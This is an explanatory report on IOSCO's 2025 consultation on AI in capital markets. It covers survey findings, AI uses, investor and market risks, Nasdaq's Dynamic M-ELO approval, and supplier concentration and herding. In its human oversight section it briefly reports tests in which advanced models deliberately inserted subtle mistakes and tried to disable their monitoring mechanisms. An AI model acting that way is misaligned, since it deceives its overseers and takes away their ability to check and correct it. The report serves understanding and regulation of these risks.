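# IOSCO's March 2025 consultation report on artificial intelligence in capital markets

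## What the report is, how its evidence was gathered, and which uses of AI it found

IOSCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* is a consultation report on how brokers, fund managers, exchanges and other firms in the securities business use AI, and how this could harm investors and markets. IOSCO, the International Organization of Securities Commissions, is the worldwide association of the public authorities that supervise trading in stocks, bonds and derivatives. It published the report on 12 March 2025 and took comments until 11 April. The report contains no policy recommendations because IOSCO wanted its members to reach a shared understanding of the technology before deciding whether they needed new guidance.

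### IOSCO and its guidance of 2021

IOSCO's members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, in some 130 jurisdictions, according to its press release (IOSCO, 2025). A board of 35 regulators sets the organization's standards. Assessors use the core set, the Objectives and Principles of Securities Regulation, as an international benchmark for national regulatory systems, according to the Bank for International Settlements' summary, *IOSCO Principles* (2023). But IOSCO cannot make a member adopt its guidance.

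IOSCO can insist that authorities cooperate with each other. Its by-laws require a national securities commission to sign a memorandum on sharing information across borders before it can become an ordinary member. IOSCO's *Resolution of the Presidents’ Committee* (2013) introduced this condition but exempted existing ordinary members. IOSCO also agreed to put pressure on members that had not signed. Markets Media's *Iosco tightens cross border cooperation* reported that they would lose their votes, their places on policy committees and the right to nominate leaders. These measures all concern the memorandum, so a member that ignored everything IOSCO wrote about AI would keep its seat and its vote.

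The organization first issued guidance on the subject in September 2021, in IOSCO's *The use of artificial intelligence and machine learning by market intermediaries* (2021). That report covered only market intermediaries (brokers and similar go-betweens) and asset managers. It set out six measures for regulators to apply to them:

1. **Responsibility:** name senior managers who answer for AI and who sign off its first deployment and any substantial update.
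2. **Testing:** have firms test algorithms away from live markets before deployment, under calm and stressed conditions, and monitor them continuously afterwards.
3. **Skills:** have firms employ people who understand the systems, including compliance and risk staff able to challenge them.
4. **Suppliers:** have firms monitor outside providers, under contracts with performance indicators and remedies.
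5. **Disclosure:** consider what firms should tell clients and regulators about their use of AI.
6. **Data:** consider requiring controls that keep data good enough to prevent bias and broad enough for the task.

Regulators "should require" testing, skills and control of suppliers, but only "should consider" the other three measures. None of the six was binding, and IOSCO told members to weigh them against their own laws and apply them in proportion to the risk.

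It also warned in 2021 that the definitions and guidance might need a later review. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 created a reason for one. People with no technical training could now use a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text that writes text in reply to a request. Firms could connect such models to their own software through ready-made interfaces, which made the models much easier to try out.

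In 2024 IOSCO's Fintech Task Force, a board-level group set up in 2022, formed an AI working group. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) led it, and staff from 17 other authorities took part, including the regulators of India, Brazil, Mauritius and Japan. The group planned to describe uses and risks in the first phase, which produced the 2025 report. The second phase, in which the group might write tools or recommendations, led to the non-binding supervisory toolkit of 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) summarizes the toolkit. The six measures stayed in place throughout, and IOSCO wrote in 2025 that they remained relevant.

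### Two surveys and four roundtables

The working group first surveyed the 33 regulators on the task force and a number of self-regulatory organizations (private bodies, such as exchanges or industry associations, that make and enforce rules for their own members) in May and June 2024. Twenty-four regulators, each answering for one jurisdiction, and six self-regulatory organizations from five jurisdictions responded. They chose from a fixed list the uses of AI that they had observed among firms in their markets or thought might come soon. They also answered questions about risks, AI-related fraud and their own supervisory work.

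With only thirty respondents, each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points. The top three uses on the regulators' list (67%, 63% and 60%) correspond to 20, 19 and 18 respondents. The percentages count respondents rather than countries, since at least two of the self-regulatory organizations share a jurisdiction. On several questions about data, models and wider risks, about half of the respondents gave no answer. IOSCO suggested that the blanks could reflect gaps in what regulators know about AI in their markets, which is plausible and affects how much confidence to place in the answers they did give.

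IOSCO then surveyed the industry in September and October 2024 through its affiliate members committee, whose 74 members include exchanges, clearing houses, investor protection funds and trade associations. Some of the trade associations forwarded the questionnaire to their own members, and 184 organizations replied. Participation was voluntary, and IOSCO did not say how many firms received the questionnaire, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. Respondents marked which of nineteen listed uses of AI applied to them, now or in the near future.

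An annex to the report describes who these 184 were. Just over half (52%) were in Central or South America and another 15% were in Africa. Only about 20% were in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia combined. About 54% were investment advisers, broker-dealers or fund managers, 12% were exchanges or trading venues, and 19% ran other market infrastructure. Most were small, with no more than about a thousand employees at 121 of them and less than $1 billion in assets at 97.

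Exactly half of the respondents had invested in AI, but only eight had spent more than $10 million on it. Six of those eight were mainly in growth and emerging markets. IOSCO inferred that the global firms that spend the most on AI had not responded.

The group also held four roundtables between May and November 2024, across Europe, North America and Asia, with financial firms, technology companies, investor advocates and academics. Such meetings provide descriptions rather than counts, but these did reach the regions that the industry survey mostly missed. The working group also read the existing literature, and it cites outside studies throughout the report to check what respondents had told it.

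### What counted as AI

IOSCO's surveys used the definition of an AI system from the OECD, an economic policy organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its input "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems may vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

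This definition of AI is very broad. It includes machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from data without explicit programming, and the working group counted even regressions and decision trees as simple forms of machine learning. A broker that forecasts tomorrow's trading volume with a regression and a broker that has a language model draft its research can therefore both say they use AI.

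IOSCO distinguished older systems from "recent advancements in AI". The older systems do one specific task with curated data and are typically deterministic, meaning that the same input usually gives the same output. The recent advancements include deep learning, which uses networks with many layers of simple computing units; generative AI, which produces new text, code, images, audio or video in response to a prompt; and general-purpose systems. IOSCO associated these newer systems with non-deterministic behavior, meaning that one prompt can produce a range of answers.

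The distinction is useful but imprecise. A deep network that scores payments for fraud will normally give the same payment the same score, so newer techniques do not always produce random outputs. Deep learning was not new either, since the 2021 report had already defined it. The working group acknowledged that the boundaries are unclear, and when it sorted the regulators' answers by type of AI, it sometimes had to guess the method from the description of the use.

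### What regulators saw and what firms reported

Regulators most often named client communications, followed by algorithmic trading, in which a computer program decides when and how to place orders. Firms most often named help with their own office work. The table pairs the closest matching categories. Both columns mix current uses with uses that respondents expected soon.

| Use of AI | Regulators and self-regulatory organizations (30) | Firms and other industry respondents (184) |
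|---|---|---|
| Communications with clients | 67% | 23% (chatbot assistance) |
| Algorithmic trading | 63% | 8% (with high-frequency trading and market making) |
| Robo-advising | 60% (with asset management) | 7% |
| Surveillance and fraud detection | 53% | 23% (all compliance technology) |
| Anti-money laundering | 50% | in the 23% above |
| Internal productivity support | 50% | 30% |
| Market analysis | 40% | 28% |
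| Internal chatbots | no such category | 26% |
| Code generation | no such category | 25% |

In trading, firms use AI mostly to prepare for trades and review them afterward. Before a trade, models process market data, estimate how far a large order would move the price, and help choose the broker, execution style and trading algorithm. Other models predict prices or gauge market sentiment from news and social media. After the trade, models analyze how well it went. By 2021, many brokers already offered "algo-wheels", software that compares the past performance of trading algorithms and recommends one for the order at hand. Respondents noted that the heavy computation complex models require can make them too slow to use where fast execution matters most.

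Exchanges and clearing houses use machine learning to predict which trades will fail to settle, and Nasdaq uses it to adjust the waiting time of one of its order types.

A robo-adviser is a service that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio automatically. Its AI can build the portfolio, watch the markets, trigger rebalancing when holdings drift from their targets, and interpret what clients write about risk and their preferences in a questionnaire or chat. In 2021 IOSCO found that most robo-advisers used simple fixed rules and only some were starting to use predictive machine learning. When firms used machine learning for advice, a human adviser usually reviewed the output before the client received it. The 2025 report describes more ambitious uses, such as personalized investment themes, but it has no figure for how many robo-advisers have moved beyond fixed rules.

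Surveillance systems look for unusual transactions among millions. Traditional systems raise an alert when a trade breaks a fixed rule. Because manipulators learn the rules and markets change, broker-dealers have added models that learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. Compliance vendors sell similar tools that scan staff emails, calls and chat messages.

Anti-money-laundering systems work in a similar way but use different data. Models search for anomalies in client behavior, language software screens names and scans news about clients, and the system ranks the alerts so that investigators can start with the most serious. Some regulators mentioned plans for federated learning, in which several institutions train one model together without sharing their data.

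Firms used generative AI much more narrowly in 2024, mainly for tasks where an error would affect an employee before it harmed a client. These included writing code, summarizing and translating documents, transcribing meetings, and answering staff questions from internal files. To answer staff questions, many firms used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant passages from a database and the model answers from them. This reduces invented answers. Some compliance teams were testing language models that draft reports of suspicious activity.

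Regulators said firms were exploring and testing uses of AI closer to the client or the market. They described experiments with virtual assistants for placing orders, and one asset manager's plan to have a model draft research papers in the style of particular analysts. The most ambitious project, which nobody had deployed, would search academic papers for trading ideas, write an economic rationale for each, write the code and test the strategy on past data. Other studies also found firms to be cautious. IOSCO cited research by the consultancy Coalition Greenwich in which 85% of asset managers used AI, but only 25% of traders at investment firms were considering it for trading shares.

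Four of the six self-regulatory organizations also reported using AI in their own regulatory work, for example to classify documents or to predict which firms carried high risk. None used it to supervise others' AI systems. IOSCO did not ask the regulators about their own use of AI.

### Why the two surveys differ so much

For algorithmic trading, 63% of regulators reported AI use, compared with 8% of firms, mostly because of how the question was asked. A regulator could tick a use after seeing it at a single firm anywhere in its market, while a firm could tick only what it did itself. Suppose a market has twenty firms, each with an independent 8% chance of using AI in trading. The chance that at least one of them uses it is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. A use can therefore be rare among firms and still be reported by most regulators.

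Differences in the survey categories explain some of the remaining gap between regulators' and firms' answers. Regulators were given one category for robo-advising and asset management, while firms were given two, with 14% choosing portfolio management and 7% robo-advising. The firms' category for algorithmic trading was broader than the regulators', which would tend to raise the firms' count, but only 14 respondents chose it.

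The sample also largely leaves out the banks and trading firms that build trading models, and a small adviser in Latin America has little reason to build them. About half of the 184 firms had not adopted AI at all, which lowers every percentage in the firms' column. Regulators probably also notice some uses more readily than others. They supervise trading and client contact directly, but they see little sign of an employee summarizing a memo with a chatbot. Four firms reported using AI to calculate the net asset value of funds, for instance, but no regulator reported that use.

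IOSCO wrote that broker-dealers and asset managers in the industry survey most often cited internal productivity support and algorithmic trading, which is hard to reconcile with the report's own chart. Only 14 respondents reported algorithmic trading, out of 99 advisers, brokers and fund managers, so the statement could be true only if each use was reported by a small share of the firms in each group. IOSCO did not publish the breakdown by group that would show whether this was the case.

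The regulator survey is decent evidence that a use of AI exists, or is expected, in many markets, but it doesn't show how common the use is within them. The industry survey gives a fair idea of what smaller firms in emerging markets were doing. Its top result, internal productivity support, applies somewhat more broadly, since it stayed in first place when IOSCO left out the emerging-market respondents. Neither survey measured how much money or trading volume depends on AI. Each covers only one point in time, in 2024, so they are weak support for IOSCO's main finding that firms are "increasingly" using AI. IOSCO called the results indicative rather than definitive.

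### Adoption since 2024

Measuring a trend requires a repeated survey, and the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have now surveyed British financial firms four times. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the share using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024. The share reached 86% in the October 2026 survey, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

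Eighty percent of the firms had also deployed AI agents, systems that plan and take actions for a user with little or no human intervention. But only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. These details come from a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which reported that about 100 firms completed the questionnaire.

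The British survey covers financial services in general. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) is closer to IOSCO's subject because it focuses on securities firms. ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, and several national authorities surveyed about 730 firms in the third quarter of 2025. Of these, 45% had no AI in use or development, and the rest described 836 uses. Ten of the uses were in algorithmic trading, three in high-frequency trading and two in robo-advising, while 87% were purely internal.

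This survey was also voluntary, and ESMA cautioned that it did not necessarily represent all EU securities firms, according to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*. Still, the ordering matches what IOSCO's industry respondents had reported a year earlier from a very different set of countries. The results also depend heavily on the size of the firms sampled. ESMA found that 96% of firms with more than 250 staff used AI or planned to, while 65% of those with ten or fewer had no use for it.

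## Risks to investors and firms: fraud, opaque models, poor data and weak human oversight

The industry survey also asked respondents how far they agreed that each of eighteen risks was material to deploying or using AI, on a scale from 1 ("disagree") to 5 ("agree"). IOSCO published the average scores in an annex, and all eighteen were above the neutral 3.

| Risk | Score | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
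| Cybersecurity | 4.26 | Model concentration | 3.62 |
| Data privacy and protection | 4.11 | Resiliency | 3.60 |
| Data issues (bias, drift, quality) | 3.94 | Operational | 3.54 |
| Model issues (such as explainability) | 3.84 | Use of common data or models | 3.51 |
| Deepfakes | 3.83 | Hallucinations | 3.50 |
| Liability and accountability | 3.83 | Concentration | 3.49 |
| Governance | 3.80 | Interconnectedness | 3.42 |
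| Outsourcing and third parties | 3.75 | Herding | 3.28 |
| Fraud and market manipulation | 3.62 | "Factual mirages/silver linings" | 3.20 |

In its main text, IOSCO wrote that these respondents put cybersecurity, fraud, market manipulation and deepfakes "among the highest types of risk", followed by model and data issues. In the annex, however, fraud and manipulation share ninth place, and model and data issues both scored above fraud and, by a smaller margin, above deepfakes. IOSCO's description fits the regulators better, as they most often named cybersecurity, data privacy, fraud, manipulation and deepfakes. However, IOSCO gave no counts, and about half of the regulators left many of the risk questions blank.

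Fraud may have scored lower on the industry question because of its wording, which covered the risks of deploying or using AI. A firm that uses no AI can still lose clients to a scammer's deepfake.

The scores are also rough. For each risk, about 70 of the 184 respondents gave no score, so each average comes from about 114 answers. If those answers had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error would be nearly 0.2 either way, even in a random sample. The small gaps in the middle of the table therefore mean little. Respondents also rated how strongly they agreed that a risk is material, not how likely it is. Someone who thought cyberattacks were rare but ruinous could have marked "agree", as could someone who thought they were frequent but minor.

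### Cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud

Attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in a firm's systems, write malicious code and forge the identity documents needed to open an account. They can also attack the firm's own AI, for example by planting false examples in its training data or feeding it inputs that make it malfunction or reveal information. Staff can also create weaknesses by giving client records to an insecure model or deploying flawed code that a model wrote. IOSCO cited a November 2024 alert from the US Treasury's financial crime unit, which reported that criminals had opened accounts with identities suspected to be made with AI and used the accounts to launder money from other frauds.

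For investment scams, IOSCO drew on *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), a study by the Ontario Securities Commission and a behavioral research consultancy. A scam usually starts with a post or advertisement. Generative AI produces these in bulk, in many languages and without the spelling mistakes that used to give them away. Once a victim replies, a language model can write the personal messages that would otherwise take the scammer a lot of labor, and tailor them to what the victim has posted online. To win trust, the scammer can add a cloned voice or a deepfake (a fabricated image, recording or video of a real person). One Ontario investor lost $750,000 after watching a deepfake of a public figure offering shares.

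The OSC cited work by Hazell (2023), an Oxford researcher who used language models to write a different deceptive email for each of more than 600 British members of Parliament. Each email cost a fraction of a cent.

Some scammers can attract investors just by claiming to use AI. An investment app called YieldTrust.ai told new investors to expect up to 2.2% a day from "quantum AI". Compounded daily for a year, that return would turn $1,000 into about $2.8 million.

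False content can also move prices. A manipulator could buy a thinly traded stock, spread AI-written news stories and analyst reports about it through many fake accounts, and then sell to the people who believed them. Trading programs that gauge sentiment from social media might react to the same posts. In 2023, researchers at Indiana University found a network of 1,140 fake accounts on X that used a language model to write posts, some of which promoted fraudulent cryptocurrencies. They found it only because its operators had made mistakes. The OSC said AI makes market manipulation through such false signals possible, but it did not measure an effect on prices.

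A randomized experiment measured how much more persuasive AI makes investment scams. More than 2,000 Canadians divided a hypothetical $10,000 among six investment offers in a simulated social media feed. The offers, which promoted exchange-traded funds, cryptocurrencies and advisory services, included legitimate investments, conventional scams and scams that the researchers had enhanced with widely available generative AI tools. Participants invested 22% more in the AI-enhanced scams than in the conventional ones.

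Some participants first read general guidance on spotting scams, which reduced investment in fraudulent offers by 10%. Others had a simulated browser plug-in that flagged high-risk offers, which reduced it by 31%. The OSC's web page for the study also gives these reductions as 5 and 17 percentage points, which implies that participants without help put about half of their money into scams. People would probably be more careful with their own savings, so this share is a poor guide to real losses. The 22% difference between the two kinds of scam is better evidence, because both were tested in the same artificial setting. But it measures only how convincing a scam is once someone sees it, not how many more scams a criminal can now send.

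Evidence from 2025 mostly concerns awareness of AI-enabled fraud. British Columbia's securities regulator, BCSC (2025), described AI as a common tool for luring investors and found that 71% of the province's residents worried about its use in investment fraud. In *Canadian Securities Administrators Encourage Canadians to Look Out for Deceptive Social Media* (2025), Stan Magidson, chair of the provincial regulators' umbrella group, said that fraudsters who target older people had recently been using AI to make their advertisements look legitimate. These sources support the view that AI-enabled fraud is widespread, but worry is a poor measure of how much money people lose.

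### Opaque models

It is difficult or impossible to explain how a large language model gets from an input to its output. IOSCO described several ways this opacity can harm investors. A model trained to maximize profit may ignore whether an investment suits the client's savings or tolerance for loss. An adviser who cannot follow the model's calculation may miss the omission and pass the recommendation on to the client.

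A conflict of interest can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose a robo-adviser ranks funds by a simple formula:

score = expected benefit to the client + λ × fee paid to the firm

Anyone who reads the formula can see that the firm has given its own income a weight of λ. If the firm instead trains a neural network on the past recommendations that earned it the most, the network may favor high-fee funds just as strongly, but no single number inside it corresponds to λ. The firm's compliance staff may not know about the bias, but they could find it by testing, for example by checking which fund the network recommends when two funds differ only in their fees.

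A firm that does not understand how its AI produces advice cannot accurately explain the process to clients. Disclosing that it uses AI does not help them judge the advice. Supervisors also have difficulty checking advice when the firm cannot explain how it was produced. Firms may have little commercial reason to make their models easier to explain. IOSCO cited a 2023 study by the Dutch markets regulator in which trading firms cared more about their models' performance than their explainability.

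### Drift, invented answers, bias and missing crises

A model can get worse even if no one changes it, because its training data become less representative as markets change. This problem is known as drift. Suppliers also replace commercial language models with new versions that may behave differently. IOSCO warned that even a slight change could alter the risks of a use that a firm had already assessed.

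Generative models also produce hallucinations, which are convincing but false answers. These ranked only fourteenth among the eighteen risks, perhaps because firms in 2024 used generative AI mainly for internal tasks, where an employee could catch the error. A false answer is more dangerous if it feeds into a trading decision or the code of a trading algorithm. Firms can set some models to give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but that answer can still be false.

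Bias can come from the data or from the design of the model. A broker that uses a model trained mostly on wealthy customers to find potential clients may misjudge everyone else or never contact them. Biased data can also lead a model to promote one provider's products over a competitor's cheaper or more suitable ones.

Historical data contain few financial crises, so models have few to learn from. Suppose a model learns from ten years of daily prices, about 2,500 trading days, of which 25 fall in a crisis. If the model were wrong only on those 25 days, it would still be 99% accurate. A firm that looked only at average accuracy would approve it, even though it would fail on the days when mistakes cost the most.

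Artificial data could fill the gap, but IOSCO cited research by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who found that when developers train models indiscriminately on the output of other models, the new models stop learning about rare cases. Crises are rare, so they could be lost in this way. A firm can avoid this by designing crisis scenarios, though it then has to guess what the next crisis will look like. A firm that buys its model from a supplier may not be able to find out what data the model was trained on.

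### Nasdaq's Dynamic M-ELO

One regulator has already had to decide whether a stock exchange could use a model that nobody can fully explain. Nasdaq's Midpoint Extended Life Order, or M-ELO, is a hidden order that must wait briefly before it can trade at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. The wait protects patient investors, such as large institutions, from faster traders who would otherwise trade with them just before the price moves. Nasdaq set the wait at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020, but customers said even this was sometimes longer than necessary.

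Nasdaq's developers then built a version with a variable wait, Dynamic M-ELO. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, is scored on the results and adjusts to score better. They trained the model on simulated trading based on data from early 2022. It scored well if more orders traded (a higher fill rate) or if prices moved less after each trade (lower mark-outs).

Every 30 seconds, the model processes 142 types of data for each stock, then either leaves the holding period unchanged or raises or lowers it by 0.25 or 0.50 milliseconds. The period starts each day at 1.25 milliseconds and normally stays between 0.25 and 2.50, so it takes at least three steps, or a minute and a half, to go from the starting value to the top of that range.

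That would be too slow in a sudden shock, so Nasdaq added a fixed rule for emergencies. If the midpoint price has moved in the past three seconds by more than a threshold calculated from the previous day's trading, the holding period rises to 12 milliseconds and stays there for at least 750 milliseconds.

In simulations, fill rates rose by 20.3% and mark-outs fell by 11.4%. Nasdaq reported a combined improvement of 31.7%, but this is the sum of two figures that measure different things and has no clear meaning.

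SEC staff approved the order type in September 2023. Their approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2023), acknowledged that the model's complete details were "not readily intelligible". Even Nasdaq would find it extremely hard to predict the exact holding period for a given stock at a given moment. The staff still approved the order type because they could understand the model's purpose, inputs and limits. However the model weighs its data, it cannot set a holding period outside the ranges in Nasdaq's rules.

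Nasdaq also published the list of 142 data types with a glossary, and a technical paper that included a study of how individual inputs affected the results. It retrains the model every week outside trading hours and uses the new version only if it performs better. Nasdaq must warn traders first if it expects fill rates or mark-outs to change by 10% or more. It needs the SEC's approval to change the inputs or the permitted ranges, but not to change the inputs' weights through retraining.

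The SEC also relied on Nasdaq's tests for unfair treatment. Nasdaq first compared results for the firms behind more than 95% of M-ELO activity and found that all of them benefited. R.T. Leuchtkafer, a commenter on the proposal, objected that this left out the least active firms. Nasdaq then tested those firms, and each had the same or better fill rates in the simulation.

Leuchtkafer also argued that Nasdaq would be exercising discretion over its customers' orders, as a broker does, because retraining could give the same order a different wait in identical market conditions. The staff disagreed, reasoning that Nasdaq fixes the procedures before each trading day and that the model gives the same output for the same inputs between retrainings. A model that is predictable in this sense can still be too complex for anyone to explain.

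The staff accepted that manipulating so many inputs would be difficult and would bring little reward, since M-ELO trades made up only about 0.12% of the value of US stock trading in July 2023. Nasdaq's claim that the model responded to market-wide conditions rather than to the activity of M-ELO users was weaker, because its own description of the inputs included the number of participants placing M-ELO sell orders.

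The reasoning works largely because the model makes a small decision. A chatbot that advises people on retirement savings has no equivalent of the 2.50-millisecond limit, because nobody can express the range of acceptable advice as two numbers. Nasdaq also ran the tests itself, using simulated trades, so the SEC approved the model before anyone had seen it work in a live market.

### Human oversight and AI agents

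A person could not approve each of Dynamic M-ELO's decisions. At one decision every 30 seconds for each of the 6,257 stocks in Nasdaq's M-ELO data, the model would make nearly five million in a trading day. People can set its limits and study its results afterward, but that gives them much less control than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

IOSCO used the phrase "human in the loop" for a person who actively takes part in training, operating or evaluating an AI system. Market participants told the working group about several ways this oversight can fail. The people whose judgments shape the system's training may judge badly. A reviewer may lack the training to recognize a bad result or the authority to stop it, and the system's designers may not know which regulations apply. Managers may sacrifice careful review for speed or profit. The model may be too complex to check, and people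 who rely on it for long enough may lose the ability to step in.

Many of these failures involve automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when it is wrong. IOSCO warned that generative AI could make this worse because its answers sound confident and relevant, and because users may come to feel they have a relationship with it. The user's experience, the design of the software and the firm's policies affect how strong the bias is. Time pressure can add to it. For example, a compliance officer with 300 alerts to clear by evening has a strong reason to accept the system's ranking.

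A second Ontario experiment tested whether investors treat advice differently when it comes from AI. In the OSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Retail Investing* (2024), participants divided a hypothetical $20,000 among stocks, fixed income and cash after receiving a suggested split. The OSC told them the suggestion came from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool. Some suggestions were sound and others were not. IOSCO reports no discernible difference in how closely participants followed the human and AI suggestions.

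This suggests that investors are open to AI advice, but not that they trust AI too much, since they trusted human advisers about as much. The researchers varied the stated source of the advice but did not test the effect of weeks of friendly conversation with a chatbot, which is closer to what worried IOSCO.

If an AI system causes a loss, it may also be unclear who is responsible. IOSCO warned that firms might disclaim liability or try to shift it to their suppliers. Regulators could then struggle to identify the responsible person and to present evidence about a very complex system. Financial firms generally told IOSCO that they remained accountable for the AI they used.

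AI agents make oversight harder because they act as well as advise, and they can change their plans along the way. A person can reject a chatbot's recommendation before anything happens, but an agent may place an order before anyone reviews it. Errors also accumulate over a task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, completes a ten-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. When several agents work together, one agent's error can become the next one's input.

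An agent may also pursue its goal in ways that break the rules. IOSCO cited tests by Meinke and colleagues (2024) in which advanced models deliberately introduced subtle mistakes into their answers and tried to disable the mechanisms that monitored them. The tests did not involve live markets.

IOSCO thought it might be easier in traditional markets to restrict what AI agents can do and to intervene when something goes wrong. It was more concerned about crypto markets, where developers were building technology for agents that trade and post on social media on their own, potentially beyond the reach of any regulator.

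## Risks to the market as a whole: shared suppliers, herding and collusion between algorithms

A firm can test its own models, but it usually can't tell how many competitors rely on the same supplier or are about to make the same trade. IOSCO called such dangers "macro risks". A flaw that harms one broker becomes a problem for the market if many brokers share it, or if many others depend on that broker. Researchers and regulators had studied these risks less than the risks to single firms, so there is less evidence about them.

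### How one supplier's failure spreads

IOSCO described three layers in which many firms may depend on a few suppliers. Cloud companies provide most of the computing infrastructure by renting out the machines that run AI. Data aggregators collect data from many sources and package it for sale. Model providers build the models, including the large ones that few companies can afford to train.

A broker may have no contract with the companies it depends on most. It might buy an AI research assistant from a software vendor that uses a model provider's language model, which runs in a cloud company's data center. If a fault shuts down that data center, the model stops working and the assistant fails at every broker that bought it. Compliance tools and client chatbots that other vendors built on the same model fail too.

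Buying a second tool may not protect a broker against outages. Suppose it has research tools from two vendors, and each is out of service 1% of the time. Both would be down together 0.01% of the time if their outages were independent, but 1% of the time if every outage came from a model that both vendors use. The broker's contracts may not reveal that the vendors share a model.

A data error can be harder to notice than an outage. If a data aggregator fails to adjust a share's price history for a two-for-one split, the price appears to halve overnight in every model that uses the data. Models designed to sell after sharp falls will then sell, even though no firm's own system is faulty. IOSCO warned that some datasets could become critical in this way, and that an attacker who corrupted one could affect all its users at once. Errors could also compound if new versions of a dataset include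 the output of models trained on older versions.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard setters, collected figures on financial firms' reliance on outside suppliers for AI in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The most detailed come from the 2024 British survey. Outside suppliers had implemented 33% of the AI uses that British financial firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. The three largest cloud providers accounted for about three quarters of cloud usage. The top three model providers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named, up from 18%.

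The rise from 18% to 44% may partly reflect timing, because the earlier survey came out a month before ChatGPT, when firms had much less reason to buy a general-purpose model. The percentages are also based on how often firms named a provider, which is a poor measure of how much they depended on it.

Firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses that came from outside suppliers as highly material to their business. Since outside suppliers provided 33% of all AI uses, only about 5% of the total were both externally supplied and highly material. A supplier's failure in 2024 would therefore mostly have interrupted work that firms considered less important. But these are the firms' own ratings, and the same firms ranked critical third-party dependencies second among AI's risks to the financial system, behind cybersecurity.

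Small firms may be more exposed. The FSB also cited surveys in which Switzerland's financial regulator found that many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside suppliers for their AI. In the regulator's 2024 survey, more than 90% of the institutions that used AI used chatbots from AI companies.

The FSB added two layers to the supply chain, computer chips at the bottom and user-facing applications at the top, and judged chips to be the most concentrated layer. It noted that open-weight models can make a firm less dependent on one provider. Their developers publish the numerical parameters that a model has learned, so the firm can run the model on its own machines. In July 2025, six of the top 25 models in a public ranking had open-source licenses. But the FSB also noted that the largest technology companies increasingly sell chips, cloud services and models together, which makes it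 more expensive for a customer to leave.

### Why regulators and firms know so little about suppliers

Securities regulators have authority over firms that trade, manage money or run markets. They have no direct authority over most technology suppliers, such as a company that rents computers to a broker. A regulator can tell the broker to demand information and remedies in its contract, as IOSCO's 2021 guidance recommends. But a small broker has little bargaining power over a global cloud company, and a broker that uses a model anyone can download may have no contract with a supplier.

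Firms often can't find out what data a supplier used to train its model, and a vendor that builds on someone else's model may not know either. Open-weight models solve only part of this problem, because a developer can publish the parameters and still keep the training data secret. IOSCO quoted the US Treasury's finding that chains of intermediaries make it increasingly hard for financial firms to track their data or verify what an AI system does.

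IOSCO couldn't establish which types of model financial firms were using, or how many were proprietary rather than open. Regulators had made some progress by early 2025, when the FSB's survey drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Many authorities asked firms how much of their AI came from outside suppliers. Only a few tried to assess how critical those services were, and the FSB saw little sign that anyone had studied in depth how easily firms could replace them.

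### From shared models to one-way trading

Shared suppliers can also cause trouble when everything works as intended. If many firms use the same models and data, they may all try to sell at once. For this herding to drain a market of liquidity, meaning the ability to trade without moving the price much, several things have to happen in sequence:

1. Many firms adopt the same model, or train their own models on the same data. This requires a few products to dominate, and firms to customize them very little.
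2. The firms use these models in similar ways. A model that summarizes emails at a thousand firms can't cause a crash. It has to guide trades in the same markets and over similar periods.
3. The models recommend the same trade at the same time. They must all receive the same signal, and the firms must act on it without a person or a risk limit stopping them.
4. The trades overwhelm the other side of the market. The herd must be large, and investors who disagree with it must be too few or too slow to buy what it sells.
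5. Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, step back. They are more likely to do so if their own models also read the selling as a sign of danger. If the falling price then leads other models to sell, the process repeats.

A standard result in statistics illustrates why even slight similarity between traders matters. It does not appear in IOSCO's report. Suppose there are N traders, each trader's net order varies around zero with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two traders' orders is ρ. The variance of the total order flow is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ²:

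Var(total) = Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ² = Nσ²(1 + (N−1)ρ)

With 100 traders and σ = 1, the standard deviation of the total is 10 if the orders are uncorrelated and about 33 if ρ is 0.1. If market makers can absorb a net flow of 30 in either direction and the total follows a normal distribution, the total would exceed that limit about 0.3% of the time with uncorrelated orders and about 36% of the time with ρ = 0.1.

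Adding more traders doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 traders, raising the correlation ρ from 0 to 0.1 increases the standard deviation from about 32 to about 318.

The formula treats ρ as constant, but in a real market it could stay near zero for years and jump in a crisis, so measurements from calm periods could understate the risk. The formula also does not show what causes the correlation. Human fund managers who read the same news already trade alike to some extent, and AI makes herding worse only if it raises ρ above the level they already produce.

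### What the evidence on herding can settle

Some market participants told IOSCO that models, datasets and uses were diverse enough to make herding unlikely. Industry respondents as a whole also gave herding the second-lowest score of the eighteen risks. But IOSCO also cited a 2020 paper by Gary Gensler, who later chaired the SEC, and Lily Bailey. They argued that finance often starts with many competing technologies and then settles on a few. IOSCO concluded that the question was open to debate and that there wasn't enough data to assess it fully.

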